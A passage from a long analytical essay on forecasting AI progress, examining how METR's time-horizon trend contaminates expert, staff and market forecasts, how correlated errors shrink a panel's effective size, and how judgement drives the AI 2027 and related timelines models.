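- effective compute depends on what computing power could have achieved with older algorithms, which a benchmark index doesn't measure.

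The result should still raise the probability of a yes, since the pace has apparently doubled with more than two years left. It somewhat supports the experts' higher figure, but even if the event happened, it would be only weak evidence against the superforecasters, who gave it an 8% chance.

Better-informed people also expected less acceleration. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR reasoned that diminishing returns make faster progress hard without a remarkable increase in inputs.

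Greenblatt's forecast may have concerned only the effect of AI on research, but the 1.9 figure measures the total change in pace. If AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, still well above his range. If the total were instead 1.3, the low end of METR's overall range, the same share would give about 1.24, and he would have been right. His forecast was probably too low, but METR's range is too wide to be sure.

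### Finding a break is easier than forecasting one

A break found in old data is weaker evidence than one predicted in advance, because trying every possible date raises the chance of a false alarm, just as rerunning a test after every release does. If progress is steady apart from random noise, an analyst who tests every date in the middle 70% of a long series at the 5% level, and reports the most striking one, will find a false change in average growth more than 30% of the time. Stricter thresholds can correct for the search over dates, but not for trying several indices and curve shapes as well.

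Holding back data helps less than it might seem. Epoch AI hid later scores from each curve, but the people who drew up the list of eight already knew that reasoning models had arrived. A forecaster in early 2024 would have had no reason to include separate lines for reasoning models, the option that did best. Ge and colleagues also relied on knowledge of how the field had developed when they decided to treat reasoning as a technology that would soon level off. They say openly that predicting whether another breakthrough of the same size will arrive takes knowledge of the field, because it can't be determined from the data.

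A curve can also bend when nothing in the underlying process has changed. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total sped up largely because Anthropic made up more of it. Someone who extrapolates the total as an accelerating curve will expect growth to pass tenfold a year, but extrapolating each company separately gives a growth rate that levels off at about tenfold.

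Anthropic faced this choice when it had to decide whether it had reached a threshold in its own safety policy, the point at which AI doubles the pace of progress. In August 2026 it thought that its models had not. On 9 November it said the same of its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, but called the assessment uncertain. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a day later the company told investors it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The decision therefore rests on an extrapolation, which outsiders can test only if Anthropic keeps publishing scores for models it hasn't released. They can test Epoch AI's faster line whenever a new public model comes out.

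## Forecasts of METR's time horizon: how a model shapes the experts meant to check it

When several curves fit the past about equally well, a forecaster might ask experts which one to believe. This works only if the experts haven't taken their numbers from one of the curves. Around the start of 2026, a well-known AI forecaster, METR's staff and a betting market all predicted METR's best 50% time horizon at the end of the year. Their medians were all between 20 and 24 hours, but this agreement is weak evidence that the predictions are right, because they all relied on METR's published trend.

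### Three forecasts of 20 to 24 hours

Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, made her forecast on 14 January 2026 and explained it a few weeks later in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*. The longest time horizon measured by then was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Extending METR's long-run trend of a little under two doublings a year gave somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of December. Cotra raised that to a median of 24 hours because recent growth might have been faster. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th about 40.

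The trend therefore accounted for nearly two of the 2.3 doublings she expected. Even her adjustment came from the same data, since she made it because the recent doubling time might be shorter.

The METR staff forecast comes from an informal poll, which a user posted in the comments on Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026*. Twelve people gave an average probability of 68% that the horizon would pass 16 hours, and ten gave an average of 29% that it would pass 32 hours. Interpolating between those two figures on a logarithmic scale gives a median of about 22 hours.

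Manifold is a site where people bet play money on future events. On 1 February 2026, its traders gave a 53% chance of a horizon above 20 hours and a 45% chance of one above 21 hours, so their median was just over 20 hours.

The market's probabilities, 71% for 16 hours and 23% for 32, were close to the staff's. Traders could read the poll below the market, and someone had also posted it on other markets about METR's horizon, including Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026*. Traders may have reached similar numbers without the poll, but only by studying the same chart as METR's staff.

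The market's median of 20 hours and the staff's median of 22 hours are similar, but they also imply different rates of progress. Measured from the release of Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 320 minutes, the market's median implies a doubling time of 208 days, almost exactly METR's old trend. The staff poll seems to date from late 2025, when the longest published horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes. Reaching 22 hours from there takes three doublings in a little over a year, or one every 134 days. If some of the staff already knew Opus 4.5's result, however, their forecast implies a doubling time of about 183 days. Whether the two forecasts confirm each other therefore depends on which starting value each group used.

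### What happened by November

Claude Opus 4.6 came out three weeks after Cotra made her forecast, and METR put its horizon at about 12 hours. One more doubling in the remaining 11 months would have reached her median of 24 hours. She quickly decided that her median was much too low, and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year if METR could measure it.

She had reasons beyond METR's main estimate. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. Still, her new guess is close to another of METR's trends. Going from 12 hours to 100 by the end of December requires a doubling time of about 108 days, which is between the doubling times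 of 89 and 131 days that METR had published in January.

By May, METR had estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, the most its tasks could measure. In November, Naam cited an estimate by Todd, based on Anthropic's capability index, that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Naam doesn't give the success rate, but it is probably 50%, because he gets much shorter horizons from similar conversions at 80%.

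If Todd's estimate is right, all three medians were slightly too low. Cotra's was too low by 0.3 to 0.7 doublings, and the result was inside her original range of 15 to 40 hours. Her revised guess of over 100 hours would be too high by at least 1.3 doublings, unless progress was extraordinarily fast in the last few weeks of the year. Her quick reaction to one noisy measurement may therefore have made her forecast worse.

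The original question may never get a clear answer, because Kinniment and colleagues used different tasks for the November update. The METR staff in the poll had anticipated this problem, giving on average only about a 60% chance that the question would have an unambiguous result.

### What the expert panel's forecasts imply

In spring 2026, LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, asked its members about METR's 80% time horizon. The highest value was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours for the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5, and the public 3.

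To find the doubling time behind a forecast, divide the number of days by the number of doublings:

$$d = \frac{\text{days}}{\log_2(\text{forecast}/\text{starting value})}$$

For the experts, $\log_2(3.4/1.5)$ gives 1.18 doublings in the 255 days from 20 April to 31 December, or one doubling every 216 days. The last column of the table shows how the results change if the model with the 1.5-hour horizon had already been out for 60 days when the survey opened.

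| Forecaster | Forecast for 31 December 2026 | Doubling time from 20 April | Doubling time from 60 days earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 3 hours | 255 days | 315 days |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 216 days | 267 days |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 209 days | 258 days |
| Todd | 6 hours | 128 days | 158 days |

The figures for experts and superforecasters are very close to METR's old long-run doubling times of 212 and 207 days. Those doubling times are for the 50% horizon, but METR reports very similar trends at 80%. By April, METR had also published faster estimates. Starting from 1.5 hours, a doubling time of 131 days gives a horizon of 5.8 hours at the end of the year, and 89 days gives 10.9 hours.

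The match suggests that many panelists anchored on the old trend, meaning that they started from it and adjusted too little, but it doesn't prove this. Anyone who expected the horizon to roughly double by the end of the year would have given a similar answer without using METR's trend. The calculation is also sensitive to rounding, since a forecast of 3 hours implies a doubling time of 255 days and one of 4 hours implies 180 days. And a median can fall on the trend line even if half the panel expects much faster progress and the other half much slower.

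The starting date is another weakness. A trend in horizons by release date should start when the record-setting model came out. This makes all the doubling times longer, and each extra month adds about 25 days to the experts' figure. The Forecasting Research Institute doesn't name the model in its summary. The adjustment matters less if the record-holding model on 31 December has also been out for a while.

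The institute's summary gives the 1.5-hour baseline but doesn't mention whether the question also showed panelists METR's chart or a doubling time. If it did, the question may have suggested the answer. Even if it didn't, panelists could have remembered the widely quoted doubling time of seven months.

The panel's answers to another LEAP question, about when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours, are evidence against simple copying. At 216 days per doubling, that would happen in September 2027, but the median expert said 2030. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030 implies a doubling time of between 2.4 and 3.2 years. The superforecasters' median was 2028, which implies a milder slowdown. So if the experts did use METR's trend, they used it only for the next eight months, and after that relied on their own view that progress would slow sharply.

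It is hard to work out a forecaster's reasoning from a number alone. Todd's forecast of 6 hours is close to the value given by the 131-day trend, but also to 6.2 hours, the midpoint in doublings between the 207-day and 89-day trends. He says he often split the difference this way until late 2025.

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added Mythos Preview with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. At 207 days per doubling, the horizon would have reached that length in late November. The experts' median then implied only 0.13 more doublings by the end of the year. Naam puts Mythos Preview at about 4 hours, which would already exceed both groups' medians. His later comparisons with companies' internal data imply 80% horizons of roughly six to nine hours, on METR's scale, for models at Google and OpenAI. Those figures are conversions from the ECI, not METR measurements, but they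 make Todd's 6 hours look much better than the panel's medians.

### How the model gets into the forecasts

A forecast is contaminated when it depends on the model it is supposed to check. Forecasts of METR's time horizon can be contaminated in at least five ways.

The experts and the model rely on the same data. Researchers, engineers and businesspeople constantly repost METR's chart, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, and the AI Futures Project has called it the best benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. Fox notes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that various experts build on the chart in their own forecasts of AI capabilities. Even if someone fits her own line to METR's data points, any errors in those points will still affect her forecast.

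Those errors could be large. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ, every horizon would be 2.3 times too long or too short, which is 1.2 doublings. Such an error would have little effect on the accuracy of a forecast of METR's next measurement, because the measurement would contain it too. It would matter more when people use the chart to predict what AI can do at work, because their predictions would all be wrong in the same direction.

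The wording of a question can also suggest the model to forecasters. Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* lists the doubling time implied by each boundary between answers, starting from GPT-5's horizon in August 2025. Eight hours corresponds to a doubling time of seven months, for example, and 16 hours to four and a half. This helps traders avoid arithmetic mistakes, but it also encourages them to choose a doubling time and read off the answer. At one point their median was about 10 hours, which implies a doubling time of roughly six months, and they gave only a 22% chance of 16 hours or more. Mythos Preview reached that level months before the deadline.

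The experts asked to check a model may include the people who built it. METR's staff, for example, know the tasks used to measure its time horizon and may see results before anyone else, so they are well placed to forecast METR's next measurement. But a poll of them is a poor test of METR's trend, because they may share the assumptions that went into it.

Experts also revise their forecasts after reading about the model. After METR reported on 5 November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had sped up, many people reconsidered when they expected transformative AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls the report the most influential new evidence behind a wave of alarmed predictions from a small community. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* covers revisions by the AI Futures Project, Paul Christiano (an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's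 board), and others. Zvi thinks many of these people should have changed their minds months earlier, and asks whether they are really so sensitive to the exact points on one graph.

Revising a forecast in response to good evidence is sensible, but counting ten such revisions as ten confirmations of METR's report would be a mistake. The forecasters did keep some independent judgement, since Zvi puts the chance of superintelligence that fully automates AI research in 2027 below 50%, while the AI Futures Project puts it above 50%.

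Finally, experts' answers can feed into a model whose output other experts then read, as can happen with the timelines model behind *AI 2027*. A trader commenting on the Manifold market about the end of 2026 noted that the AI Futures Project had begun to rely on METR's 80% horizon instead of the 50% one, and so planned to create new markets on the 80% horizon. If the AI Futures Project later cited those markets in support of its model, that evidence would partly reflect the project's own influence.

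### How many independent forecasts a panel is worth

The cost of shared errors is easy to calculate. Suppose $n$ forecasts each have an error variance of $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two have a correlation of $\rho$. The error variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl(1+(n-1)\rho\bigr)$$

With independent errors, $\rho$ is 0 and the variance is $\sigma^2/n$. The effective number of forecasts is the number of independent ones that would give the same variance as the actual panel:

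$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

If the errors of LEAP's 60 superforecasters had a correlation of 0.5, the panel would be equivalent to $60/30.5$, or about two, independent forecasters. A thousand superforecasters would also be equivalent to about two, because the effective number cannot exceed $1/\rho$. Reducing the correlation to 0.1 would make the original 60 equivalent to almost nine. An organiser with a large panel would therefore gain much more from reducing this correlation than from recruiting more people.

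We can explain the correlation by splitting each forecaster's error into a part $c$ that everyone shares and a part $u_i$ of her own. Suppose each part is typically half a doubling. A single forecaster is then typically off by 0.71 doublings, while the average of 60 forecasts is typically off by 0.50, because averaging removes nearly all of the individual error but none of the shared error.

Forecasters can share an error without copying the same model. For example, 60 forecasters who had never heard of METR would all miss a breakthrough that nobody could have foreseen. A high correlation between forecasters' errors therefore doesn't prove that they copied a model. We also can't estimate that correlation from how much a panel disagrees on one question, because the disagreement reflects only individual errors. Three medians between 20 and 24 hours could share a tiny error or a huge one. Measuring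 the correlation requires outcomes for many questions, which AI forecasters rarely have.

### Testing whether the experts add anything

For someone who already has a trend forecast, the more useful question is whether the experts improve it. One forecast encompasses another if the other adds no predictive information to it. Economists test this with a regression:

$$\text{outcome} - \text{model} = \lambda\,(\text{expert} - \text{model}) + \text{error}$$

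For time horizons, all three quantities should be in logarithms, so that the differences are in doublings. The left side is the model's error, and the term in brackets is how far the expert departed from the model. If $\lambda$ is near 0, these departures don't help predict the model's error, so the model encompasses the expert and a forecaster can ignore her. If $\lambda$ is near 1, the outcome tends to be close to her forecast, so the expert encompasses the model.

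When $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1, the best combination uses both forecasts, and $\lambda$ is the expert's share of the weight. Suppose the model forecasts 10 hours and the expert 20. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the best combination is about 14 hours, half a doubling above the model's forecast and half a doubling below the expert's. Ang and colleagues' regressions for US inflation apply the same idea to several forecasts at once.

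The test needs experts who disagree with the model. Over several questions, the standard error of $\lambda$ is roughly

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{\sum_k d_k^2}}$$

where $d_k$ is the expert's departure from the model on question $k$, and $s$ is the typical size of the errors left over. With ten unrelated questions, leftover errors of 0.6 doublings and departures of one doubling, the standard error is 0.19, so the test can easily tell 0 from 1. With departures of 0.05 doublings, it is 3.8, and the test is useless.

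LEAP's experts differed from the model by about that little. The 207-day trend from 1.5 hours gives 3.52 hours at the end of 2026, and the experts' median is 0.05 doublings below that. If the outcome were 8 hours, the trend would be too low by 1.18 doublings, and dividing that by the experts' departure gives a $\lambda$ of −23. Todd departed from the same trend by 0.77 doublings, so his forecast would give a $\lambda$ of 1.5. The experts' figure is meaningless, because a small change in their median would switch it from a large negative number to a large positive one.

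Contamination can therefore push $\lambda$ above 1 as well as towards 0. Suppose an expert's private information deserves half the weight, but she moves only a tenth of the way from the model towards what that information suggests. The outcome will then tend to be five times as far from the model as her forecast is, so $\lambda$ will be about 5. A value well above 1 means that the experts are right about the direction in which the model will miss but adjust too little. Cotra's January forecast may be an example. If we take the trend as 19 hours and the outcome as 35, the middle of Todd's estimate, her forecast of 24 hours gives a $\lambda$ of 2.6. But this is one forecast scored against an estimate, so it only illustrates the calculation.

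### People sometimes copy and sometimes ignore

Experiments outside AI show that a forecast people see can influence them too much or too little.

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students factual questions about Switzerland, such as its population density. The students answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy. In some conditions they saw the average of the group's earlier answers, or everyone's individual answers, before answering again. Their answers became more alike and they grew more confident, but the group's combined estimate didn't reliably become more accurate. An organiser who saw only the final answers could easily have taken the students' agreement as a sign of accuracy.

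Goodwin and Fildes (1999) found nearly the opposite problem in *Judgmental forecasts of time series affected by special events*. Participants forecast sales that occasionally jumped because of a promotion. Some also received a statistical forecast, which was reliable in ordinary periods but made no allowance for promotions. The best strategy was to accept this forecast in ordinary periods and adjust it for promotions, but participants often changed it in ordinary periods and made little use of it as a starting point when there was a promotion.

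People therefore don't always follow a model they are shown. The students in one of the two experiments saw other people's answers, while the participants in the other saw the output of a statistical method. People may trust a crowd more readily than a formula, especially if they can see the data and think they have spotted a pattern. AI experts see METR's trend both as a fitted line and as the opinion of colleagues who repeat it.

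LEAP's experts may have made both mistakes. If they anchored on METR's old doubling time, they relied too much on an outdated model and too little on the shorter estimates METR had published three months before the survey.

### When using the model is sound

An expert who wants the most accurate forecast should normally look at METR's trend. It summarises years of measurements, and few people could reconstruct it from memory. Starting from the trend and adjusting it for a stated reason, as Cotra did, is good forecasting practice. Someone who needs a single number to plan for the end of the year has no reason to reject her forecast just for starting from a model.

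Cotra's forecast of 24 hours fails only as an independent check on METR's trend, because it is mostly based on that trend. Combining her forecast with the model's also counts the model twice. For example, suppose the model gives 20 hours and an expert's own information points to 60, but she moves only a tenth of the way towards 60 on a log scale and reports 22. Averaging her report with the model's forecast on the same scale gives 21 hours, whereas averaging the model's forecast with what she knew would have given 35.

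### Keeping the check independent

The simplest remedy is to ask experts for a forecast, show them the model, then ask again. The organiser can use the first answer to check the model and the second as the better-informed forecast. The size of the revision measures the model's influence. If an expert first says 40 hours, sees a trend forecast of 20 and changes her answer to 28, she has moved about halfway to the trend forecast, measured in doublings. This works less well for a famous chart, because many experts will have seen it before the survey. Recruiting people who have never seen it rarely helps, since they may also know little about AI.

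An organiser can measure the chart's effect more directly by randomising who sees it. Suppose individual forecasts typically differ by one doubling. With 300 experts split into two equal groups, the experiment has about an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 0.3 doublings. With 60 superforecasters, the shift would have to be about 0.7 doublings for the same chance. The organiser could instead show one group METR's 207-day trend and the other its 89-day trend. Both are real estimates, so neither group would be deceived, and in April 2026 they implied 3.5 and 10.9 hours for the end of the year. If the groups' medians were also far apart, the organiser would know that the panel was largely repeating the trend it saw.

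Panelists should also record which charts, models and other people's forecasts they used. Cotra's account is a good example because it gives her starting value, the trend forecast, the size of her adjustment and the reason for it. An organiser could then compare panelists who used METR's trend with those who didn't. This comparison would be weaker than a randomised one, because people who follow METR probably differ in other ways too. But it would be much better than guessing the trend's influence from the final number, as with LEAP's 3.4 hours.

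Finally, the organiser can ask for specific reasons why the trend might fail, with a probability for each. *METR Time Horizons* gives one reason to expect slower growth, the rising share of computing spending that goes to reinforcement learning. Cotra's reason to expect faster growth is that longer projects are easier to divide. People can rarely split a one-hour debugging task, but a year-long project is often a collection of tasks that each take a few weeks. If AI agents can reliably do 80-hour tasks and keep good records, teams of them might make progress on projects of almost any length, which would sharply raise the time horizon.

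Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because even well-organised projects benefit when everyone understands the whole, and splitting up a six-month project cleanly might take two months. But a panel could forecast part of it directly, such as whether a team of agents will finish a particular month-long project by a given date. There is no well-known trend line for that question, so the panelists would have to rely more on what they know about AI agents.

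## The AI 2027 timelines model: expert judgement inside the model

METR's trend influenced the forecasts of people who were supposed to check it. In the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of very fast progress, expert judgement influences the extrapolation instead. The model starts from METR's data, but nobody has measured most of the quantities it requires, so its authors supplied their own estimates. Their dates have since moved by years in both directions, once by 18 months with almost no new data on AI.

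The scenario was faster than its authors' median forecasts. In *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, one of them explains that the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median of 2028 for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, though he still thought 2027 was the most likely single year. Others on the team had later medians, and the post's writer suggests treating the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case.

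### Extending the time horizon

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) predicts when a leading AI company will have a superhuman coder. It defines this as an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of the system for every human research engineer, using 5% of its computing budget.

The AI 2027 timelines forecast uses two models. The simpler one extends METR's 80% time horizon until it reaches the task length that a superhuman coder would have to handle. It then adds time for the system to become fast and cheap enough, and subtracts a little time because companies have better AI systems than they have released. A simulation draws most inputs at random from the authors' ranges and repeats the calculation thousands of times. The spread of the resulting dates is the forecast. The table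 gives the main inputs, with 80% intervals in brackets.

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon in March 2025 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | METR's measurement |
| Doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | same | judgement, from several measured trends |
| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) | judgement |
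| Chance that growth is faster than exponential | 45% | 40% | judgement |
| Extra time to become fast and cheap | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | same | judgement, from price trends |
| Lead of unreleased models | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | same | judgement |

Only the starting value is a direct measurement. Lifland and Jurkovic chose a doubling time between METR's figures, which were seven months since 2019, 3.5 months since 2024 and 2.5 months on SWE-bench Verified.

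Lifland and Jurkovic disagree most about the required horizon. Lifland's is 80 times as long, measured in working hours. He thought a superhuman coder would need to handle six-month tasks in a real company, but he raised this to ten years on METR's scale because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and its human testers are slower than the best engineers.

The model also assumes that AI will speed up AI research before a superhuman coder arrives. Lifland estimated that algorithms would improve at 1.1 times the normal speed at the start and 8.5 times at the end. Halfway, the intended formula gives 1.87 times, but a coding error that the authors disclosed in December 2025 gave 3.06. Algorithms account for half of progress in the model, and computing power, which AI doesn't speed up, accounts for the other half. Overall progress at the halfway point should have been 1.4 times as fast as normal,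 but the code made it twice as fast. The error moved the median date by about nine months.

### Adding gaps after a benchmark

Lifland trusted the second model more. It begins with the date when AI systems reach a score of 1.5 on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine learning problems. He took that score to be about the level of the best human. The model then adds up the time needed to get from there to a superhuman coder. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that shares credit for the report, supplied a second opinion from two professional forecasters. These are the median estimates, in months of progress at the pace of 2024.

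| What AI still has to master | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without automatic feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Speed and cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

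Lifland and Jurkovic say they had decent data only for long tasks and for speed and cost. For those two items combined, the outside forecasters at FutureSearch gave an estimate just 1.3 months longer than Lifland's. Nearly all of the 32-month difference between their overall estimates comes from the items with little data.

For example, to estimate six months for working without automatic feedback, Lifland guessed how much harder RE-Bench would be without repeated attempts, multiplied that by a guess at how much harder real work is than this version of RE-Bench, and then reduced the result because AI systems would have solved part of the problem already. He asked OpenAI's o3-mini to combine the ranges, got 0.8 to 45 months, and kept the answer because it seemed about right. FutureSearch's forecasters were more worried about the loss of feedback. AI systems had consulted RE-Bench's scoring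 program 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts, which suggests that losing it would hurt AI systems more.

In April 2025 the time-horizon model gave a median of 2027 for both Lifland and Jurkovic. The benchmarks-and-gaps model gave 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. Each then made an overall forecast that allowed for wars, recessions and other factors outside the models. These forecasts were 2030 for Lifland, 2028 for Jurkovic and 2033 for FutureSearch. The forecasters therefore used judgement both to set the models' inputs and to adjust their outputs.

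### A curve that reaches infinity

titotal, the computational physicist who later criticised LEAP's question about scenarios, published a long critique of both models in June 2025. The most damaging part concerns the faster-than-exponential curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the initial doubling time is $T$, the time needed for $n$ doublings is

$$t_n = T\,\frac{1-0.9^n}{0.1}$$

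As $n$ grows, this approaches but never exceeds $10T$. With $T$ at 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, in December 2028, regardless of the starting horizon or the length of task a superhuman coder must handle. A Reddit user had tested this by lowering the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The table shows how that change affects the authors' central estimates, before any adjustment for cost or for AI's help with research.

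| Starting horizon | Curve | Months to Jurkovic's 1.5 months | Months to Lifland's 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Constant doubling time | 45 | 73 |
| 15 minutes | Each doubling 10% faster | 29 | 37 |
| 15 nanoseconds | Constant doubling time | 206 | 234 |
| 15 nanoseconds | Each doubling 10% faster | 45 | 45 |

On the faster curve, dividing the starting value by 60 billion delays Jurkovic's date by only 16 months. In the Reddit user's full simulation, the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035 because about half of the simulated futures used slower curves.

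Lifland answers that anyone who greatly lowers the starting value should also lower the chance of faster-than-exponential growth. He and Jurkovic thought such growth slightly less likely than not. They argue for it on the grounds that long tasks share many skills, so going from one month to two should be easier than going from one day to two. That reasoning doesn't apply to nanoseconds. This is a fair reply to the extreme test, but it doesn't answer titotal's main complaint. The argument about shared skills supports some kind of acceleration, but the authors gave no reason for this particular curve or for the 10% figure. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data almost equally well, and one reached infinity by 2030 while the other reached only a few months.

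The model also had a problem when it was run backwards. Its formula for how much AI speeds up research implied that progress in 2025 was already about two thirds faster than in 2022, but Jurkovic himself thought AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%.

titotal also found that one part of the analysis had no effect on the result. The authors had fitted an S-curve to RE-Bench scores and predicted a score of 1.5 sometime in 2026, but the simulation ignored the fit and used dates that the forecasters had chosen. Lifland said the fit had informed his choice. (titotal at first accused the authors of hiding this input, then withdrew the charge because a table in the report does list it.) A graph that the project's members shared as *AI 2027*'s prediction hadn't come from the model either. When Lifland compared it with simulated futures that matched the scenario, he agreed that it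 wasn't representative.

### What the authors changed

In May 2025, a month before the critique appeared, Lifland had revised both models after comments from Peter Johnson. His median moved from August 2027 to February 2029 in the time-horizon model, and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the model with gaps.

The largest change was a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, which added 13 months to the time-horizon forecast. Making accelerating growth unlikely at short horizons and more likely at long ones added another five months and partly addresses the nanosecond test. Lifland also replaced the fixed 10% with a range, which added only one month. This small effect is weak evidence that the figure doesn't matter, because a range around the same central value should leave the median about the same.

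These revisions involved hardly any new facts about AI, so they show how far the date could move when one careful person reconsidered how to write the equations.

After titotal's critique, Lifland agreed to correct parts of the write-up and to drop the argument that an accelerating curve was more likely because companies were releasing models sooner after training them. Shorter delays make growth in released models look faster than it is, so they count against an accelerating curve. He still disagreed with titotal about method. In December 2025 the authors added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement, which they consider unavoidable because there isn't enough evidence for a conclusive extrapolation. I think most of titotal's objections still apply despite that disclaimer, but they count against the precision of the dates more than against 2027 as a possibility.

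### Other people's inputs in Epoch's model

An older comparison shows more clearly how judgement affects a model's forecast. Epoch AI's Direct Approach, released in May 2023, estimates when AI will become transformative, meaning that it makes the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year. The model uses scaling laws to estimate how much computing power such a system needs, then projects when developers could afford it. Epoch's default inputs extend past trends, and its staff don't present the result as their overall view.

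Hadshar replaced three of these inputs with forecasts from the 2022 tournament: current spending on the largest training run, growth in that spending, and the pace of algorithmic progress. The tournament's forecasters had expected spending to grow and algorithms to improve much more slowly than Epoch assumed.

| | Epoch's defaults | Superforecasters' inputs | Experts' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median arrival | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
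| Chance by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| Chance by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| The forecasters' own answer for 2070 | | 3.75% | 16% |

Three inputs moved the median by 29 years for the superforecasters and 16 for the experts, and growth in spending mattered most. The 2065 date mainly reflects doubts about whether companies would keep spending, though a reader who saw only the date might think it came from a calculation about computing power.

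The last row is more surprising because, even with the superforecasters' own inputs, the model gives a chance 14 times as high as the one they gave when asked directly. For 2070, changing the inputs lowered the probability by 23 percentage points, but the result was still 49 points above the superforecasters' direct forecast. Most of the disagreement must come from the inputs Hadshar left alone and from the structure of the model, which also depend on somebody's judgement. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because Epoch drew on research that came out after the tournament closed, and about a third of the experts who answered these questions worked in fields other than AI or existential risk.

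### From time horizons to coding speed and revenue

The AI Futures Project replaced the *AI 2027* timelines model with the AI Futures Model at the end of December 2025. The new model forecasts when an automated coder will arrive, meaning an AI system so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is a slightly weaker milestone than the superhuman coder. The project's members think that quantitative extrapolation has a better record than intuition alone, but each still publishes an overall judgement alongside the model's output.

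The model at first used METR's time horizon to estimate how capable an automated coder would have to be. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that this approach had huge weaknesses. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does, and people disagree strongly about how sharply the trend will accelerate. The required horizon and the degree of acceleration were two of the inputs that drove the 2025 forecast.

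In August 2026 they added two other ways to set the level. One extends the leading company's revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, up to the revenue they guess a company with an automated coder would have. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. In its simplest form, the part of uplift above 1 grows exponentially:

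$$u(t) - 1 = (u_0 - 1)\cdot 2^{t/d}$$

Kokotajlo estimated that uplift $u$ was 2 in August 2026, that $u-1$ doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, $u-1$ grows from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028.

The evidence for the starting value was poor. A METR study had found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because developers who rely on AI were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff had put it at 4 in an April survey. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, the model gives spring 2030 for a starting value of 1.04 and September 2027 for a value of 4. His doubling time was also a compromise. The staff surveys implied about 3.5 months after a correction for one unusually strong model, and he lengthened this partly out of respect for the impressions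 of Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt.

After adjusting for what the model leaves out, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. All three used the same model and could see the same evidence. Halstead lowered the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%, only because the higher figure felt overconfident. Lifland moved his date later to allow for unknown errors. He noted that the same instinct had worked well for him in 2025, when he predicted 2030 and his preferred model's date was December 2028.

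### Back to 2027

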